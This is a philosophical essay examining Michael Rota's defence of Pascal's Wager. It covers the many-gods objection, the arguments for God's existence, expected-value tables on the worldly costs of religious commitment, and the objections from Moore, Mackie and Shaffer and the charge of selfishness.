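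An example from Jackson and Rogers shows that the rule needs some qualification. A man named Peter divides his credence among eight worldviews, with 0.5 for atheism, 0.2 for universalism (the view that everyone goes to heaven), 0.03 each for Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism, and 0.01 for Christianity. The rest goes to two worldviews with long but finite afterlives. Atheism ranks first over the first hundred years, but one lifetime becomes negligible as the afterlives go on. Islam eventually ranks first because the example gives it a hell twice as painful as the Hindu and Mormon ones.

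Universalism was by far the most probable worldview with an infinite reward, but Peter gains nothing by believing in it, since on that view he goes to heaven whatever he believes. So the rule should cover only religions whose rewards depend on practising them, and it picks the most probable of these only if their stakes are similar. Jackson allows for different stakes when she says a Christian could also argue that there is more to gain or lose if Christianity is true. Peter's example is also a warning for Rota, because Peter gives atheism the same credence of one half that Rota requires for Christianity, and atheism still loses to a religion with a credence of 0.03.

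Duncan accepts that probability matters but thinks nobody can make the comparison. He argues that a morally perfect god would not refuse salvation to people for innocent beliefs. Philip Quinn had replied that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so God wrongs no one by withholding it. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved sweets, but the teacher still acted wrongly.

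Duncan therefore gives any god who saves only one group a probability far below 1 percent. Scripture is slight evidence for a god who saves only Christians, but a god who saves only non-believers would have a less arbitrary policy, since it would reward people for respecting the lack of evidence. Duncan doubts that anyone can tell which consideration is stronger, and concludes that the wager gives no answer.

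That conclusion damages Jackson's rule much more than it damages Rota's argument. Duncan assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, whereas Rota's reader thinks Christianity is at least as likely as not. Duncan also applies his low probability only to exclusive forms of Christianity. But if he is right about those, a reader with a credence of one half must give nearly all of that credence to forms in which God also saves good people of other beliefs. Committing then improves her chance of heaven less, and *G* depends more on the other goods on Rota's list, such as gratitude to God and awareness of his love.

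### Who can grant one half

Rota thinks the probability of Christianity is far above one half, according to Apologetics315. He argues that every contingent being, meaning one that might not have existed, has a cause, and that the whole group of them also has a cause, which requires a necessary being outside the group. His next argument is about fine-tuning, in particular that of the cosmological constant, a number in physics that has to fall within a tiny range for life to be possible. He uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to argue that a value in this range is much more likely if God exists. Finally, he argues that the resurrection of Jesus is the best explanation of the historical evidence.

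Jordan sees three possible gaps in the argument from contingency. Rota's principle is that every contingent being has a cause, but "why are there any contingent beings?" is a request to explain a fact rather than a being. It may also be necessary that some contingent beings exist, just as a race must have a winner though no particular horse has to win. Finally, causes are often events or activities rather than beings, so whatever explains the group of contingent beings might be neither one of them nor a necessary being.

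One objection to the fine-tuning argument is that there may be many universes, a few of which were bound to permit life. Rota replies that a larger share of them would permit life if God made them, so finding that ours does is still evidence for God. Pate found this unclear, and there are two reasons to doubt it. God might care how much life there is, not what proportion of universes contain it. And observers could only find themselves in a universe that permits life, whatever the proportion.

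These two arguments, even if they succeed, support Judaism and Islam as much as Christianity. Suppose they persuade a reader to give God's existence a credence of 0.8. To give Christianity a credence of one half, she must think it 62.5 percent likely that Christianity is true if God exists. Most of the support for that figure has to come from the evidence for the resurrection, with some help from Rota's argument that Christianity makes sense of human life. Duncan thinks the New Testament is at best very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians, because its authors wrote decades after the events and were not eyewitnesses, and because other religions also have scriptures and reports of miracles.

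Pate complains that Rota defends Christianity without really arguing that other religions are wrong. This is a serious omission, because Rota's reply to the many-gods objection tells readers to compare religions. Rota has a partial defence, since evidence that Jesus rose from the dead is also evidence against any religion that denies it. Pate doubts that this settles the matter, because God might have raised Jesus and also revealed himself in other religions. That possibility weakens the claim that Christianity is the only true religion, but it does little to weaken the wager, because such a god would have no obvious reason to penalise someone for living a Christian life.

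Many readers will also start the comparison from their own religion. A Jewish agnostic with deep ties to her community may find conversion to Christianity unthinkable, and she arguably does nothing wrong by weighing only Judaism against a secular life. She would then avoid the many-gods objection, but the wager would favor Judaism for her and, by the same reasoning, Islam for a Muslim doubter, much as Diderot said.

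A reader without such ties may accept the arguments for God but find the historical evidence inconclusive. If she divides her credence of 0.8 equally among Christianity, Judaism and Islam, she gives each about 0.27. Rota's premise about a credence of one half then doesn't apply to her, and Jackson's rule produces a three-way tie. She has good reason to practise some religion, but she would need more evidence, or a view about which religion offers the most, to choose among the three.

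## The costs of commitment and the moral objections

A reader who gives Christianity a credence of one half, and naturalism nearly all the rest, still has to ask what she would lose by living a Christian life if there is no God. Rota admits three kinds of drawbacks in his book. Prayer, church and religious study take time. Some people dislike the thought that God has authority over them. And a convert may face disapproval from people she cares about.

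Rota also thinks a religious life has worldly benefits. Pascal had promised his reader that "you will win thereby in this life", and Rota looks to social science for support. In Christianity Today he cites Harold Koenig of Duke University and colleagues, who found that people who actively practise a religion are more likely to have stable families, higher self-esteem and a sense of purpose. Other researchers found that religious people live somewhat longer and give more to charity. The philosopher Randolph Feezell distinguishes the argument that we are better off now if we believe from Pascal's argument about the long-term benefits of believing truly. Rota uses both, because any benefit that doesn't depend on God's existence reduces the loss if false (*L*).

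### Churchgoing and life satisfaction

The most exact figures Rota quotes come from Lim and Putnam's *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* (2010). They surveyed a national sample of Americans in 2006 and again in 2007. In an average case, controlling for other variables, they predict that 28.2 percent of people who attend a service weekly will be "extremely satisfied" with their lives, against 19.6 percent of those who never attend. They compare the gap to the difference between good and very good health, or between a family income of $10,000 and one of $100,000. These comparisons make 8.6 percentage points sound large, though on the same figures about 72 percent of weekly attenders are less than extremely satisfied.

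Lim and Putnam surveyed people twice, so they could examine what produces the difference. Science News' *Connected at church, happy with life* describes a comparison of religious people who had reported similar satisfaction and the same number of church friends in 2006. Only those who had made more friends at church by 2007 had become more satisfied. Lim and Putnam conclude that religious people are more satisfied because they attend services regularly and build social networks in their congregations. They found little evidence that private or subjective aspects of religion matter independently of attendance and friendship. Church friendships help only people with a strong religious identity. In that group, according to Science News, a third of people with three to five close friends in the congregation were extremely satisfied, as were nearly 40 percent of those with eleven or more.

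This is better evidence than a single survey could give, but it doesn't settle cause. Someone whose life is improving may find it easier to make friends. People who dislike church also tend to stop going, so church probably suits the average weekly attender, but it may not suit a newcomer.

The findings are awkward for Rota because his argument is partly for people who don't yet believe. An agnostic can go to church and make friends there, but she can't simply decide to have a strong religious identity. Until she acquires one, her new friendships may do little for her satisfaction, even though churchgoing takes up her time from the start.

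Pate, who has Asperger's, raises a related problem. He takes Rota to be saying that only sociable, likable Christians get the earthly benefits of faith, and he asks about believers who struggle socially. Lim's view that religion improves well-being only for people who build friendships at church supports Pate's concern. Rota briefly advises readers on finding a loving Christian community, but some people find that hard. For someone whom a church has already treated badly, going back could be the greatest burden of commitment.

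So *L* is probably above zero for some readers, and for them committing doesn't dominate not committing. The expected-value argument can still succeed. In an earlier illustration, the Christian goods were worth 110 and a religious life had a net worldly cost of 10 whether or not Christianity was true. If we keep the credence at one half and let the worldly cost vary, the results are:

| Net worldly cost of a religious life | Expected value of committing |
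|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 40 | 15 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 110 | −55 |

On these numbers, a lonely churchgoer with a worldly loss of 40 should still commit. Rota's evidence about health and happiness therefore helps his argument, but the argument doesn't need it as long as the Christian goods are worth more than twice what a person gives up for a religious life.

St Paul seems to have thought the cost was high, since he told the Corinthians that if Christ has not been raised, Christians are "of all people most to be pitied". Jackson replies that a much better outcome if Christianity is true can outweigh even a bad one under naturalism, and that Paul could also accept that religion has worldly benefits. Rota takes the passage to describe a case in which Christianity has no chance of being true. On that reading Paul isn't addressing Rota's reader, but his remark is still a warning against assuming that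 a mistaken Christian loses almost nothing.

### When commitment may cost a life

In a country that persecutes Christians, committing to Christianity may lead to death. Rota grants that the force of the wager is "less evident in such cases". He weighs a life needlessly cut short, if Christianity is false, against everything bad about ignoring God, if it is true. He argues that accepting a serious danger is rational if avoiding it would expose you to one that is worse and more likely. He concludes that a person at risk of martyrdom should still take the wager if, after careful thought, she puts the probability of Christianity at 50 percent or more.

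Suppose the years she would lose are worth 100, in addition to the ordinary cost of 10. If execution is certain, the worldly cost is 110 and committing is worth −55, as in the last row of the table. The Christian goods would have to be worth more than 220, instead of the assumed 110, to make committing the better choice. Committing is still the better choice if the risk of execution is below 45 percent.

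Many Christians would say that union with God is worth far more than 220 on this scale, and Rota's conclusion follows if they are right. But she now has to judge that the gain is greater than the value of most of her remaining life, whereas in ordinary circumstances she only had to judge that it was greater than the value of some lost time and a few strained friendships. The conclusion therefore no longer depends mainly on the credence of one half.

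Her beliefs about God's mercy also matter more here. If God saves everyone in the end, or readily forgives people who keep quiet under threat, she loses much less by not committing. She may also have a third option, since prayer, reading and moral effort are possible in private. Someone who prays at home and tells the police that she doesn't may keep many of the Christian goods at much lower risk. Whether God would accept this is a question of Christian doctrine outside the wager's scope.

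### Should belief follow the evidence alone?

Some critics would reject the wager even if it required no sacrifice. Rota quotes the English philosopher G. E. Moore on the claim that a person in doubt should choose the belief that promises the greater reward. Moore said the claim seemed to him "absolutely wicked". The objection is that intellectual honesty requires us to believe what the evidence supports, and a reward for believing something doesn't make it more likely to be true.

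Rota accepts most of this. He writes in Christianity Today that "our minds shouldn't be for sale," and he agrees with critics who reject any wager that urges belief for its benefits without looking at the evidence. He instead recommends a course of action. An agnostic who prays "If you're there, God" asserts nothing she thinks is false. Going to church while undecided seems no more dishonest than visiting a house before deciding whether to buy it.

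Costs and benefits are good reasons for action. Rota compares a Christian who has doubts to a husband who thinks his wife might be having an affair. The husband shouldn't leave her on that basis alone, because he has so much to lose if he is wrong. That possible loss is relevant to whether he should leave, but it isn't evidence about whether she is faithful. The case for acting on the stakes is strongest when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is why Jordan calls the wager a tie-breaker. Moore could tell someone in that position to suspend belief, but that person would still have to decide whether to go to church.

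This answer is incomplete if religious practice affects belief, as Rota expects. In the book he suggests that a person who seeks God may receive evidence, such as a religious experience or a sense of God's presence, or may come to see that the arguments are good. Love of truth could then be a reason to seek God. Jackson attributes a similar idea to William James, who thought it hard to evaluate a religion from outside.

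In Christianity Today, Rota also appeals to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Someone living an ungodly life will resist believing in a God who disapproves of it. As she tries to be good and seeks God, the conflict fades and belief becomes easier.

Moore should not object to looking for evidence. The appeal to dissonance is more troubling, because the same process would make a false religion easier to believe. A person who lives by the rules of the cult in Rota's example would also come to feel less conflict with its teaching. Rota could answer that dissonance has already biased the unbeliever against God, so changing how she lives removes that bias. That may be true of some people, but a religious life could also bias her toward belief, and she would find it hard to tell which had happened.

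### Acting as if God exists

Philosophers separate belief from acceptance, which is a decision to act on a claim whether or not one believes it. Jackson distinguishes a doxastic wager, in which one chooses to believe or takes steps toward believing, from an acceptance wager, in which one prays and goes to church as if God exists. She classes Rota's as an acceptance wager, so Moore's complaint does not apply to it, at least at first.

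Shaffer (2017), in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager*, argues that acceptance alone doesn't win the prize. He assumes that God saves believers and damns disbelievers, whatever either group accepts:

| | God exists, you believe | God exists, you disbelieve | No God, you believe | No God, you disbelieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept that God exists | ∞ | −∞ | finite loss | finite loss |
| Accept that God does not exist | ∞ | −∞ | finite gain | finite gain |

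Shaffer cancels the infinite values in each row, and the remaining finite values favour accepting that God does not exist. He adds that the traditional result returns if accepting that God exists reliably leads to believing it.

The cancellation is doubtful, since ∞ plus −∞ has no defined value. Shaffer's sums also leave out the probabilities, including the chance that practice will lead to belief. With finite values, these are easy to include. Suppose the Christian goods, worth 110 in total, go only to believers, and committing raises your chance of coming to believe by 50 percentage points. With a credence in Christianity of one half and a worldly cost of 10, committing is worth (½ × ½ × 110) − 10 = 17.5. Committing remains the better choice as long as it raises the chance of belief by more than about 18 points.

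Rota's wager can therefore survive Shaffer's assumption, but this weakens his answer to Moore. If the goods depend on believing, the agnostic has a motive to practise *in order to* believe, and she is again trying to acquire a belief for its rewards. Shaffer also doubts that half-hearted acceptance will produce belief. He thinks the wagerer must accept, in every context, everything she has good reason to think follows from God's existence. A prayer that begins "If you're there" falls well short of that, and the condition that makes it honest may also make it less effective at producing belief.

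Rota is better off denying Shaffer's assumption. Several of the goods on his list, such as helping others on their way to God, don't obviously depend on firm belief. If God also welcomes sincere seekers who don't yet firmly believe, the agnostic can gain a great deal while letting her beliefs follow the evidence.

### Mackie's charge of self-deception

In *The Miracle of Theism*, the atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie criticized Pascal's own advice to behave like a believer until belief follows, calling it "suppressing one's critical faculties". Mackie thought Pascal would beg the question if he replied that the practice leads to a deeper understanding, because Pascal had already conceded that reason can't show whether belief in God is a deeper understanding.

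Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal's Wager*, agrees with Mackie that working up a belief would be irrational for people who see no good grounds for preferring any religion. But he defends the wager for someone who finds the evidence for Christianity strong but remains uncertain. Christianity teaches that original sin has damaged human reason and will, so she may suspect that her remaining doubts come from this damage. Feser compares her to the mathematician John Nash in the film *A Beautiful Mind*, who decides to ignore his hallucinations until they trouble him less. Ignoring them restores his reason, and Feser thinks ignoring her doubts could do the same for her.

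The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Nash has reasons to distrust his hallucinations that are independent of them and of any disputed theory, while the doubter's reason to distrust her doubts comes from Christianity, which is what she doubts. Other religions, or a cult, could explain doubt in a similar way. The idea may carry some weight with someone already close to conviction, but a doubter with a credence of one half has about as much reason to trust her doubts as to distrust them.

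Rota doesn't need Feser's defence. His own advice to Christians, to take credible objections to their beliefs seriously, is safer. A person can pray every day while still reading the best critics of Christianity, and if her credence falls well below one half, Rota's argument no longer supports carrying on. Mackie's charge would apply if she practised in order to stop noticing the objections.

### Is the wager selfish?

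The remaining objection concerns motive. Voltaire thought the idea of winning and losing was beneath the dignity of the subject. Richard Dawkins suggests that God might respect a courageous sceptic far more than Pascal with his "cowardly bet-hedging". William James, whom Jackson quotes, wrote that in God's place we would probably enjoy "cutting off believers of this pattern from their infinite reward".

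One reply is that a person can wager for the sake of God or other people, since several of the goods on Rota's list are goods for them. Rota thinks the ultimate good of human beings depends largely on their relationship with God, so helping others to reach God would be helping them, in his words, "in the most important way possible" (quoted in Patheos' *Faith, Evidence and the Abundant Life*). A person can act for these reasons without being sure that God exists, just as she might write to an old friend who may have died.

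Rota also defends self-interest. In Christianity Today he says that it isn't wrong to want to be happy forever. He thinks the charge of selfishness makes sense only when pursuing your own good hurts others, and trying to get to heaven doesn't send anyone else to hell. Jackson similarly distinguishes self-interest, such as brushing your teeth, from selfishness, such as eating both pieces of pizza when there are two hungry people.

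Another objection is that God might disapprove of self-interested faith. Rota points to the parable of the prodigal son, who went home because he was hungry and whose father welcomed him anyway. Rota agrees that it is better to love God for his goodness, but he is addressing people who waver, and he thinks that a faith partly rooted in self-interest can grow into that kind of love. This answers James well, because the reader is estimating what she would gain if *Christianity* is true, and the parable suggests that the Christian God is generous to people with mixed motives. Dawkins's God, who prefers honest sceptics, is a rival hypothesis and belongs in another column of the table.

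Rota's claim that seeking heaven harms nobody is less secure. A convert's husband may lose her company on Sundays and feel that she has become a stranger, and the children of a martyr lose a parent. Anyone who counts benefits to other people as a gain from committing must also count harm to them as a loss. Religious people's greater giving to charity may offset some of that harm, though probably not for the people who suffer it.
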